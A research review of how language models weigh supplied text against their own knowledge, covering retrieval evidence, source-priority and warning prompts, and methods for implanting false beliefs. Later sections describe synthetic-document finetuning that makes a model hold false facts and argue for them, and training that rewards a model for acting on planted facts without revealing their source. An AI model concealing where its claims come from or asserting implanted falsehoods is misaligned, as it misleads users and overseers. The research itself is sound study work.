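Features that matter in a constructed experiment can have little effect in ordinary documents. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 1,329 fact-checked claims and 5,490 pieces of evidence about them, mostly from web searches. Half of the search evidence didn't clearly support or contradict the claim, or wasn't enough to settle it. The team compared this material with two constructed sets, one made from templates and one based on Xie and colleagues' passages.

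Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, judged each claim as true, false or neither, with and without the evidence. The score averages how far the three probabilities move in the direction the evidence supports, each as a share of the largest possible move. Suppose supporting evidence raises "true" from 0.4 to 0.7 (half of the possible rise), lowers "false" from 0.5 to 0.2 (60% of the possible fall) and leaves "neither" at 0.1. The score is then (0.5 + 0.6 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.37.

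In the set based on Xie and colleagues' passages, supporting evidence had more influence when it shared more words with the claim. This correlation was low in the natural evidence. References to outside sources had little influence in either set, as Wan and colleagues had also found. Llama used refuting passages less when they were long, and both models used refuting evidence more when it came from a fact-checking site.

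The low correlation for word overlap doesn't overturn Wan and colleagues' result on relevance. Both studies used real web text, but Wan and colleagues made models choose between two opposing paragraphs, so a small advantage in relevance could decide the answer. Hagström and colleagues showed models one piece of evidence at a time and took most of it from the top of the search results, so its relevance varied less. They also measured similarity by shared words, which was the weaker predictor in Wan and colleagues' data. Finally, features occur together in natural documents and can hide one another's effects, whereas editing a document changes mainly one feature.

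Even so, the results on natural documents limit what we can conclude from the editing experiments. Placing the question at the top of a page may reliably increase that page's influence, but similarity to the question can still explain little of why one real page influences a model more than another. This matters more for predicting a model's answers than for manipulating them. Tests on larger models would help, since Pythia is an old model without post-training and the two models behaved very differently.

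Hagström and colleagues suggest that fact-checking articles are influential because they often combine an assertive tone, a direct response to the claim and several arguments. Counting shared words would miss much of this kind of relevance.

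## Instructions to follow, check or doubt the text

Developers can instruct a model how to treat search results, whose content they don't control. They can set source priority, which is whether the model should follow the text or its own knowledge when the two disagree ("answer only from the document"). They can also tell the model to check the text ("make sure the passage is reliable first") or warn it of deception ("this passage may be deliberately misleading"). Many prompts combine these instructions, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the answers.

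Any of these instructions might make a model accept fewer false claims. The harder goal is discernment, which means accepting true claims more often than false ones:

discernment gap = share of true claims accepted − share of false claims accepted

A warning can make a model more sceptical without making it better at telling true reports from false ones. Suppose a model accepts 90 of 100 true reports and 90 of 100 false ones. If a warning cuts both numbers to 60, the model accepts fewer reports but still accepts true and false ones equally often. If the model instead accepts 85 true reports and 50 false ones after the warning, the gap between them has grown from zero to 35 percentage points. Researchers who try to protect people from misinformation face the same problem. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* cites a reanalysis of games that teach players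 to spot manipulation, which found that the games made players more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true from false.

### Choosing between the text and the model's knowledge

Telling a model which source to prioritize can change its answers more than almost anything in the text itself. Jeripity Venkata gave five models 100 of his questions about films, books and other subjects, each with a one-sentence document containing a wrong answer. The models answered each question twice, under different prompts. One prompt told them to use only the document. The other told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

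Every model gave the document's wrong answer essentially every time when told to use only the document. When the models were told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. Without that instruction, Gemini had followed the document almost every time, even after committing to its own answer, so it evidently could ignore a false sentence when told to use its own knowledge but didn't do so by default.

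These percentages appear to leave out responses that matched neither the document's answer nor the model's original one. Jeripity Venkata's breakdown by popularity implies that about half of Gemini's responses and a third of Claude's matched neither. Some of these may have been the original answer in different words, since the scoring looked for matching text. The instruction worked less well on obscure subjects. DeepSeek adopted the wrong answer on 76% of questions about the least popular subjects and 39% of those about the most popular.

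*Task Matters* found that models followed an instruction to ignore supplied text much less reliably. It tested each model on questions for which the model consistently endorsed one answer and rejected another. The model then received a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly, along with an instruction to ignore everything supplied and answer from its own belief. GPT-5.2 gave its own answer in 89.2% of cases when the passage agreed, 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd and 33.7% when it was plausible.

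Several differences could explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 read full passages, and the contradicting answer appeared in a list of options. The questions came from data sets that record more than one acceptable answer, so some of GPT-5.2's beliefs may have been weak. The prompt also included no warning that the passage might contain errors.

Stronger wording didn't solve the problem. Given a passage that plausibly contradicted it, the small model Mistral-7B kept its own answer 19% of the time when told to "try" to use its own knowledge and 23% when told that it "MUST". OLMo2-7B's average score across the tasks fell from 45% to 31% with the strongest wording. Adding an explanation to the contradicting passage made the instruction even less effective. Qwen2.5-7B kept its own answer 48.5% of the time without an explanation and 28.1% with one.

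A prompt can also let the model decide whether to follow a document. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a strict prompt that told it to follow the document literally and a loose one that asked it to make a reasonable judgement. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed documents less often than with the strict one, and the rate fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose. This behaviour is closer to discernment, because the model defers less when it has knowledge to compare with the text.

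An instruction to always trust the supplied document, or to always trust training knowledge, applies whether the document is true or false, so testing it only on false documents can't show whether it helps overall.

### Asking for a check

Lai and Huang tested true and false texts in *FutureBench*. Of their 3,629 questions, 1,827 concern events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the training cutoffs of the five models tested on those questions. The other 1,802 concern events between November 2024 and April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study. Each question has one passage that supports the right answer, one that supports a planted wrong answer, and one that doesn't contain the answer.

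GPT-5.1's adoption rates in earlier sections came from the study's baseline prompt, which let the models choose between the passage and their own knowledge. A second prompt, Verify, instructed them to check whether the passage was sufficient, consistent and relevant, and to abstain if it wasn't. It also included the instruction "Use the context as the primary basis for your decision" and allowed the models to use their own knowledge only to detect obvious contradictions or unsupported claims.

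The table shows the results with the baseline prompt, then with Verify.

| Model | Before cutoff: adopted false answer | Before cutoff: right answer from true passage | After cutoff: adopted false answer | After cutoff: right answer from true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% | 93.4% → 89.0% | 82.7% → 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 82.9% → 65.0% | 88.8% → 76.9% | 82.0% → 62.5% |
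| GPT-4.1-Mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 65.8% | 94.1% → 94.0% | 86.6% → 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% | 92.0% → 91.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% → 60.9% | 71.6% → 56.0% |

On events before the cutoff, Verify made all five models worse in both respects, mostly because they abandoned correct answers. GPT-5.1, for example, newly adopted the false answer on 599 questions, 552 of which it had answered correctly with the baseline prompt.

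The same instruction could cause opposite mistakes on one question. Lai and Huang asked o4-mini which caucus the politicians Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021. With the baseline prompt, it correctly answered "America First Caucus" whether the passage it read was true or false. With Verify, it abstained when the passage was true and answered "Freedom First Caucus" when the passage was false. Verify caused both mistakes on 195 of the 877 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly with both passages under the baseline prompt.

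On events after the cutoff, only o4-mini adopted significantly more false answers with the Verify instruction. Claude, Llama and DeepSeek adopted fewer, almost entirely because they abstained more, and they also abstained on many true passages. Llama's adoption of false answers fell by 12 percentage points, but its accuracy on true passages fell by 19.5. A rough measure of discernment, accuracy on true passages minus adoption of false answers, got worse in all six models. It fell from 0 to −4.9 points in Claude and from 5.7 to −10.5 in o4-mini.

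A negative gap is odd because it means a model took the planted answer from false passages more often than it took the right answer from true ones. Differences between the passages may partly explain this. The automatic checks ensured that each true passage contained the right answer, but not that it stated that answer as plainly as the false passage stated the planted one. If the true passages were less direct, a prompt requiring sufficient evidence would make models abstain more often on them. The results may therefore overstate the harm from Verify, though this wouldn't explain why o4-mini adopted more false answers.

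Some passages didn't contain the answer, so the models should have abstained. With the baseline prompt, Claude abstained on 80.9% of those about events after the cutoff, GPT-5.1 on 59.7% and GPT-4.1-Mini on 27.0%. GPT-4.1-Mini could answer only 4.8% of the questions about these events unaided, so most of the answers it gave were presumably guesses or details taken from the passage.

### Separating the check from the priority

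The "Verify" prompt told models both to check the passage and to prefer it, so Lai and Huang compared four prompts on the 902 most recent questions. "Passage first" told models to prefer the passage but didn't ask them to check it. "Weigh both" told them to weigh the passage against their own knowledge and to prefer that knowledge if the passage seemed wrong. The table shows how often five models adopted the false answer.

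| Model | Baseline | Passage first | Verify | Weigh both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 69.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 96.7% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 95.1% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 94.5% |

The "passage first" prompt, which told models to prefer the passage, raised adoption in every model, and switching from it to Verify lowered adoption again. In Llama, adoption rose 6 points and then fell 17.5, ending below where it started. In o4-mini, it rose 15 points and then fell less than 2. The check may not be the only cause of the drop, because Verify also told models to abstain if the passage was insufficient, while "passage first" told them to fall back on their own knowledge.

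A reliability check can fail even when the prompt doesn't make the passage the main source. With two other prompts, o4-mini had to judge the passage's reliability and could answer from its own knowledge if it found the passage unreliable. It adopted 89.5% of false answers with one prompt and 93.0% with the other, both more than with the baseline. A fluent false report is relevant, complete and consistent, so it passes the check, and the model is then instructed to use it.

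Asking the model to compare the passage with its own knowledge didn't reliably help either. Lai and Huang took 31 recent questions that o4-mini had answered correctly without a passage but wrongly with Verify. They asked it to state what it knew, say whether the passage agreed, and then answer. It still gave the false answer in 27 cases, and it never mentioned its earlier answer or pointed out a conflict in its explanations.

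The "Weigh both" prompt cut o4-mini's adoption rate to 69.0% but barely changed the other four models' rates. Lai and Huang didn't test this prompt on true passages, so o4-mini may simply have become more reluctant to use any passage.

### Warnings and missing knowledge

Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that warned of deliberately misleading passages and told the models to trust their own knowledge when a passage conflicted with it. On events before the cutoff, every model adopted fewer false answers than with the baseline prompt, while accuracy on true passages changed by less than one point. On questions GPT-5.1 could answer unaided, its adoption of false answers fell from 33.1% to 12.9%. GPT-5.1 also gave 546 of the 552 right answers that it had given up with Verify.

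This discernment comes mostly from the models' own knowledge. Because true passages agree with what a model remembers and false ones don't, a rule that favours memory rejects mainly false passages. Adoption also fell on questions the models had failed to answer unaided, from 76.4% to 54.1% for GPT-5.1. The models may have had partial knowledge of these subjects, but Lai and Huang don't report accuracy on true passages separately for these questions, so general caution could also explain the fall.

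*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from a one-sentence warning that the supplied text might be unreliable. Three copies of a model debated a question and voted, after some or all of them had read a false passage. The warning recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy, and did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. The paper tested three open-weight models on common sense, general facts and moral judgement, subjects on which a model can often find the answer without the passage.

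Telling a model to prefer its own knowledge doesn't help when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose one article names Richard McPhail as Home Depot's next chief executive and another names a different finance executive. A model with a June cutoff has no memory of the appointment to compare with either article. The only part of Lai and Huang's warning it can still follow is the advice to use the text "cautiously" in such cases, which applies equally to both articles.

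The advice can even do harm. The model learned in training that Ted Decker runs the company, so it might treat the true article as contradicting its knowledge and therefore, under the warning prompt, as probably wrong. A developer could avoid this by giving the model today's date and explaining that its knowledge may be outdated, but the model would then have little reason to reject the false article.

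Lai and Huang tested the warning on events after the cutoff with only one model, o4-mini. Its adoption of false answers fell from 82.3% to 75.2%, and its accuracy on true passages fell by 2.5 points, a small gain in discernment. The gain may come partly from questions o4-mini could already answer, since it knew 10.0% of the recent answers, more than any other model. Asking it to answer from its own knowledge before comparing that answer with the passage didn't help, and adoption was 84.1%.

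A warning can also be tailored to a particular text. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles and invent evidence for them. Over several rounds, it rewrote the evidence to remove conflicts with common knowledge. GPT-5 rated the credibility of the subtlest claims at 1.94 out of 5 without the evidence and 3.91 with it. The researchers then had another model infer what deceptive purpose the evidence might serve and warn the model rating the claim, which consistently reduced such increases in credibility. But all 4,800 claims were false, so the test can't show whether the warning would also make models doubt true ones, as the warning about misleading notices apparently did with Gemini-3.6-Flash.

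### Teaching a model the tactics of misinformation

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* provides the best evidence that a prompt can improve discernment without supplying the missing facts. The researchers had GPT-4o label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims reviewed by professional fact-checkers, then sorted the tactics into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. A briefing described the groups, how common each is and which tend to appear together. A separate reminder explained that a persuasive technique shows how someone communicates a claim, not whether it is true.

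The researchers tested the briefing on GPT-4o-mini with 240 of the 800 false claims described earlier and 40 true ones about the same eight events, which all happened after the model's training cutoff. The model saw each claim alone, with no source or article, and rated how believable it was from 1 to 7. It answered in the role of 50 simulated American adults. The researchers repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

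The table shows the average ratings of the 40 true claims and of the roughly 100 false claims that each model had said it had no reliable basis to judge.

| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini: true | GPT-4o-mini: false | Gemini 2.5 Flash: true | Gemini 2.5 Flash: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 3.75 | 5.26 | 4.38 |
| Consider whether the claim is accurate | 3.89 | 3.65 | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Reminder only | 4.19 | 3.78 | 5.45 | 4.17 |
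| Tactics only | 4.20 | 2.90 | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Tactics and reminder | 4.69 | 3.03 | 5.40 | 3.44 |

The tactics and the reminder together raised belief in true claims and lowered belief in false ones in both models. The gap between belief ratings for true and false claims grew from 0.28 to 1.66 points in GPT-4o-mini and from 0.88 to 1.96 in Gemini. Asking the models to consider accuracy had little effect, presumably because it gave them no new way to judge the claims.

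When told only about the tactics, Gemini became more sceptical but not more discerning. Its belief in true claims fell and its belief in false ones didn't, apparently because it counted persuasive language against accurate claims too. The reminder corrected this, but it also told the model to assess each claim's plausibility separately from its style, and to doubt only claims that were both implausible and full of persuasion tactics. The briefings also made the models name the tactics they saw before giving a rating, and this extra step may have helped by itself.

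The choice of claims probably made the task easier than judging real news. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, and for four fifths of them its prompt included the researchers' list of persuasion strategies. The true claims came from news outlets, official sites and Wikipedia, and many are dry facts, such as the length of the Olympic boat parade. The briefing may have taught the models to separate propaganda from plain reporting, which helps them identify false claims only when those claims sound like propaganda. For example, an article that calmly names the wrong finance executive as Home Depot's next chief uses none of the listed strategies, while an accurate warning about a dangerous drug may use several.

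The two models may also have known some of the true claims. The researchers asked the models what they knew about each false claim but not about each true one, and Gemini's training ran until January 2025, after most of the events. The 50 simulated adults add little breadth to the evidence, since all their ratings come from the same model judging the same claims about eight events.

In another test, GPT-4o wrote 2,000 false claims with different amounts of guidance on persuasion. When GPT-4o-mini had no briefing, its average rating rose from 2.68 for claims written without guidance to 2.94 for those written with detailed guidance. The full briefing more than cancelled this increase. The researchers didn't test claims whose author knew about the briefing and avoided the tactics it describes.

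The same briefing helped people much less. Among 749 American adults, it widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by an average of 0.23 points, a difference that could be due to chance. On topics they found unfamiliar, the gap widened by 0.42 points. Their average belief in true claims was almost identical with every briefing, so the briefing didn't make them more cynical.

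## Whether the model believes a claim or only goes along with it

When Jeripity Venkata told five models to use only the supplied document, they gave the document's wrong answer essentially every time. This shows that they followed the instruction reliably, but not whether they took the answer to be true. A model can use a claim by building an answer on it, or attribute the claim by naming its source ("according to the document"). It treats the claim as true when it relies on it in later reasoning unrelated to the document and keeps it when someone disputes it without evidence.

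The difference is easiest to see when the same sentence appears in different kinds of text. Suppose a model with a June 2026 cutoff reads that Richard McPhail has become chief executive of Home Depot. The sentence could come from a novel, a hypothetical that begins "Suppose that", or a news report. The table gives a sensible response to three requests in each case.

| Text | Who runs Home Depot in this text? | Address a letter to Home Depot's chief executive | Is it true that McPhail runs the company? |
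|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | McPhail | Ted Decker, with a note that this may be out of date | It happens in the novel, which is no evidence either way |
| Hypothetical | McPhail | Ted Decker, with the same note | The user only asked to suppose it |
| News report | McPhail | Richard McPhail | Yes, according to the report |

Most experiments on knowledge conflicts use a question like the first one, which has the same answer for all three texts. A high adoption rate therefore can't show whether the model believes a report or treats it as a story.

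Attributing a claim to its source doesn't show whether the model believes it, either. A careful person might write "According to CBS News, McPhail is the new chief executive" because they believe the news but haven't checked it, and a sceptic might write the same sentence to avoid vouching for it. The letter is a better test because the request doesn't mention the text, so the model has to decide for itself whether the claim applies.

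### Testing how deep a belief goes

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested 24 false facts on Llama 3.3 70B. Some were absurd, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, and others were subtle technical errors. The rest were false accounts of events before or after the model's training cutoff, including a claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS.

They compared several ways to make the model believe these facts. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and kept the most convincing one for each fact. For synthetic document finetuning (SDF), they trained the model further on 40,000 model-written articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true.

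They then measured what they call belief depth in three ways. The first was generality, or whether the model applied the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. Believing that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F should affect the code a model writes for a smart oven, its safety advice for a commercial bakery and its estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompting and SDF both did well here, except on absurd facts.

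The second measure was robustness. The researchers told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Models trained with SDF mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model that it was true.

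The third measure compared the model's internal numbers for the implanted fact with those for true statements, using probes like those Pradhan and Goley trained to detect suitable methods. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most prompted facts as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with examples of implanted falsehoods, could tell prompted falsehoods from true statements, but it failed to detect the most plausible SDF facts, including all those about events after the cutoff.

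Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting changes how a model uses a fact but doesn't produce deep belief. This conclusion is well supported for facts that contradict a model's memory. For example, a model that stops giving 450°F as the answer can return to the temperature it learned in training.

It is less clear how firmly a model should hold a claim it can't check. If a model has read one report of an appointment and a user says that reliable sources contradict it, the model can reasonably become less sure. The SDF models often didn't, which would be a fault in a model that reads the news. The after-cutoff facts were also unusual, because the researchers had picked surprising real events and implanted versions in which those events hadn't happened. The unmodified model therefore already found many of the false versions plausible.

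The stricter probe's result doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the implanted facts either. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected those words. The researchers also found that one such probe relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. The model may therefore represent an implanted fact similarly to a hypothetical, even when it answers as if the fact were true.

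### Naming the prompt as the source

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed in a labelled slot in its system prompt, because researchers who study how models behave under false beliefs otherwise have to train a new model for each set of facts. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never named the slot or the prompt as the source, even in the reasoning it wrote before answering.

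The unmodified model, Qwen3-8B, almost never passed. When it went along with a false fact in a practical task or an estimate, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. On simple questions about the fact, 9% of its responses passed.

The researchers then trained the model on documents about false facts. Each document followed a prompt with its own fact in the slot, so the model learned to write as if whatever was in the slot were true. Its pass rate on simple questions about facts it hadn't seen in training rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

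One test fact, supplied as a sentence in the prompt, was the invented claim that the actor Tom Hanks had retired in February 2026 to make pottery. When asked about his upcoming films, the trained model treated the claim as a memory, writing in its reasoning, "I remember that in February 2026, he announced his retirement". It then made up a name and a location for his studio. This behavior is close to what the researchers wanted, but it would be harmful in an ordinary assistant because the user couldn't tell that the claim rested on one supplied sentence.

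The training worked least well for facts dated after the cutoff. On every test, the trained models did worse than models given SDF on the individual fact. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no knowledge of these events, so it attributes the fact to the prompt. Rewriting the facts as news articles or policy documents lowered the pass rate from 77% to about 40%, because the model named its source more often. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of facts after training, but at most 20% of its responses did so without naming the prompt.

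A model should name the source of a claim it can't check, so it may fully accept facts from after its training cutoff and still have a low pass rate on them. The low rate shows that the model keeps track of where the claim came from, which a person who believes a newspaper report can also do.

The researchers also had a user dispute the fact twice, the second time by claiming that authoritative references stated the opposite. The unmodified model endorsed the fact at the start and still held it at the end in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. The first message asked whether the fact was accurate, so the 0.6% partly reflects conversations in which the unmodified model rejected the fact before the user objected.

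### Words for falsity inside the model

Behaviour can't show whether a model internally represents a claim as false while responding as if it were true, so Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They used a Jacobian lens, which is related to the readouts Walters and colleagues used to track an athlete's old and new clubs through a model.

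The lens first estimates how activations at an earlier layer would affect the last one, then turns the result into scores for words:

word scores = U × norm(J × h)

Here h is the list of activations at a middle layer. J is a Jacobian, a table of numbers fitted in advance that approximates how much each activation in the last layer changes when one in the middle layer changes. "Norm" rescales the result, and U is the model's own final step, which scores every word. The highest-scoring words are the ones the middle layer is pushing the model towards producing, whether or not it ever produces them.

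The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words at each position meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model had read the fact.

| Model | False fact | True fact |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| SDF on one fact, reading that fact | 0.006 | not reported |
| SDF on one fact, reading other false facts | 0.324 | not reported |
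| Trained on many facts in the slot | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The unmodified model evidently registered many of the false facts as false. Training on many facts almost eliminated that signal for facts in the slot and weakened it elsewhere. For well-known falsehoods in the system prompt but outside the slot, the count fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so part of the change is a general loss of sensitivity to falsehoods in the prompt.

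A low count shows only that words for falsity are missing near the top of the list, not that the model believes the claim. The model could be treating the claim as fiction or be undecided. This matters most for claims the model can't check. If a false report of an appointment is plausible, the model has no reason to flag it as false, but it may not accept the report either.

In a second stage of training, the researchers rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the pass rate further, but they warn that it also made the rate harder to trust, because the model may only have learned to stop mentioning its source. In one failed run, the model passed every time because it wrote almost no reasoning in which it could mention the prompt.

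The lens gave a partly independent check, because the reward didn't depend on it. After the rewarded stage, the model was less likely to stand by facts with a higher falsity count when the user objected (a correlation of −0.37). The model showed no such relation before this second stage.

### Copying from the text and recalling from memory

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it gives a supplied answer or a remembered one. Much of this work concerns attention heads, small components in each layer that pick out pieces of earlier text and carry information from them to the point where the model is about to write. A head that attends to "Google" and makes "Google" more likely as the next word is in effect copying it.

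Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave two models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The small model GPT-2 gave the true answer in 4% of cases, and the larger Pythia 6.9B in 30%. Several attention heads in GPT-2's later layers promoted the supplied answer. Two others attended to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than recalling "Apple".

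These observations come from scores for each component, which are only descriptive. To test for a causal effect, the researchers multiplied the two opposing heads' attention to the supplied answer by five. GPT-2 then gave the true answer about half the time. A similar change to three heads had the same effect in Pythia.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found a comparable division in older models that were given a false capital city and then asked about it. "Context heads" retrieved the answer from the text, and "memory heads" recalled it from training. On average across eight models, switching off context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off memory heads raised the share of supplied answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

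Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one true and one false sentence about a capital, and it chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. It mostly copied the answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it separately, so an answer that matches a model's memory may still come from the supplied text.

These results may extend only partly to newer models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) confirmed the main findings for GPT-2 and Pythia. But they found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B, where changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

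They also found that the wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the heads. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2's share of true answers rose from 5% to 50% without any change to the model. The original prompt evidently led the model to repeat a sentence it had just read, which has little to do with trusting that sentence. More than half of the original prompts were also about cars or electronics, where a product's name often contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007".

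### A direction that shifts reliance

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single setting that controls whether a model relies on the supplied text or its own knowledge, whichever attention heads carry out the choice. They trained models to answer questions such as "Where is Paris?" after a false sentence placing Paris in England, with an instruction either to ignore the sentence or to rely only on it. The trained Llama, Mistral and Gemma models followed both instructions with 85% to 95% accuracy.

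The researchers then copied activations from a run with one instruction into a run with the other, to see which layers changed the answer. In each model, they found a direction in a single layer (a fixed pattern of changes to its activations) that encoded the choice. How far the activations lay along this direction determined whether the model answered "France" or "England". The same direction worked in versions of the models without this special training, including versions without any post-training. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to create the direction, though it may change where the activations usually lie along it.

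Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found such a direction more simply. They averaged a layer's activations for questions asked alone, then subtracted the average for the same questions after a conflicting passage. At the end of a new prompt, they added a multiple of the result:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

A positive α pushes the model towards its parametric knowledge, and a negative α pushes it towards the context. On one set of conflicts between the two, a positive α raised Gemma-2-9B's share of remembered answers from 32.8% to 80.9%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 46.5% to 54.6%. A negative α raised Qwen3-8B's share of supplied answers from 36.7% to 56.0%.

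The direction also helped models use retrieved documents, recall long conversations and follow written rules. Lou and colleagues take this as evidence of a general preference for information in the prompt. Such a preference is unlikely to be belief, because it also covers rules such as "answer in three sentences", which are neither true nor false. Strengthening it might make a model rely more on both novels and news reports.

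The interventions on heads and directions are causal evidence, since changing the model's internals changed its answers. But the researchers found these heads and directions using knowledge conflicts. Lou and colleagues, for example, derived their direction only from questions that a model answered correctly in five different wordings. Their tests with retrieved documents, conversations and rules went beyond such conflicts, but measured how well a model used the text, not whether the model believed it. When a model reads about a person it doesn't know, its memory heads have no specific answer to supply. Pushing the model away from the text might make it abstain, guess or answer as before, and the experiments on conflicts can't show which.

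### The same answer on different evidence

Even if we knew that a model believed a claim, we still wouldn't know how much evidence it would take to change its answer. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the content of a belief, which is what the model predicts now, from its weight, which is how many new observations the prediction is worth.

They used coins that land heads with an unknown probability. If every probability is equally likely at first, a coin that has shown k heads in n tosses has this chance of heads on the next toss:

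probability of heads = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Two beliefs can have the same content but rest on different amounts of evidence. One head in two coin tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimated 50% chance of heads. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 60% and the second only to about 51%.

To measure weight, the researchers gave a model some evidence, added new tosses and asked for an estimate. They repeated this with different shares of heads to see how strongly the estimate depended on each part:

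weight = number of new tosses × (effect of old evidence ÷ effect of new evidence)

If a model has seen 16 new tosses and the old evidence affects its estimate twice as much as the new evidence, the old evidence counts as 32 tosses. An ideal reasoner always counts 64 old tosses as 64, whether it sees every result or a summary such as "32 heads in 64 tosses".

Nine open models gave 64 coin tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they saw every result, and of 9 to 151 tosses when they saw a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64. The weight also depended on the wording of the question, even when the correct answer was the same. Qwen3.8-27B treated the summary as 151 tosses when asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, and as 107 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. Gemma-3-27B treated it as 13 tosses when asked for that probability.

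In another condition, which more closely resembled a news report, the researchers told the models that a source had reported the coin's probability of heads, and that either 95% or 55% of the source's earlier reports had been accurate. An ideal reasoner would trust the less accurate source less from the start and drop its report once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models they tested in most detail, only Qwen3-32B did both.

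Models did much better when they reasoned in writing first. Three of them wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Li and colleagues propose that a model works out the weight of its evidence again from the text each time it answers, rather than keeping a running count, so the result depends on how the text presents the evidence.

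This also limits what steering can show. In two small models, the researchers added a direction that made the model predict heads as if it had seen a different set of tosses. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the effect remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% for a prediction based on real tosses. An unrelated passage of the same length left the effect in place. But in Qwen3.8-27B, the steered prediction lasted about as well as one based on real tosses.

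Unlike the experiments on capital cities, these tests involve claims that a model can't check against its training, because the coin is imaginary. But estimating a coin's bias is easier than weighing news reports. The bias is a single number and each toss is equally good evidence of it, whereas news reports differ in reliability and may copy one another.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

Someone might object that a language model has no beliefs at all. A person who learns of McPhail's appointment remembers it in other conversations and connects it with the rest of what they know. A model that reads the same article computes each answer from the text it is given, and it no longer has the claim after the conversation ends unless the software has saved it.

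Some of the experiments support this objection, because their results make it hard to say what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the false law of gravity. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when they asked it to criticize a text that stated it. In the coin experiments, a model could give the same evidence quite different weight depending on which of two equivalent questions it was asked.

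The usual reply is to define belief by behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does, and Slocum and colleagues based their approach partly on his work. Sutradhar and Roger similarly define a model as believing a fact if it behaves as if it does. On this view, belief comes in degrees, and people have inconsistent beliefs too. For example, someone may know that a lottery ticket is almost certainly worthless and still plan how to spend the winnings.

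A model that is only pretending to believe a claim can pass tests of belief. When one researcher told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly, it scored 100% on four earlier tests. The researcher then tried a case where pretending would conflict with another of the model's goals, asking about drinking bleach as a sports drink. Models rarely recommended it, whether they had been given the false claim in the prompt or trained on documents about it, so the test couldn't distinguish pretence from belief.

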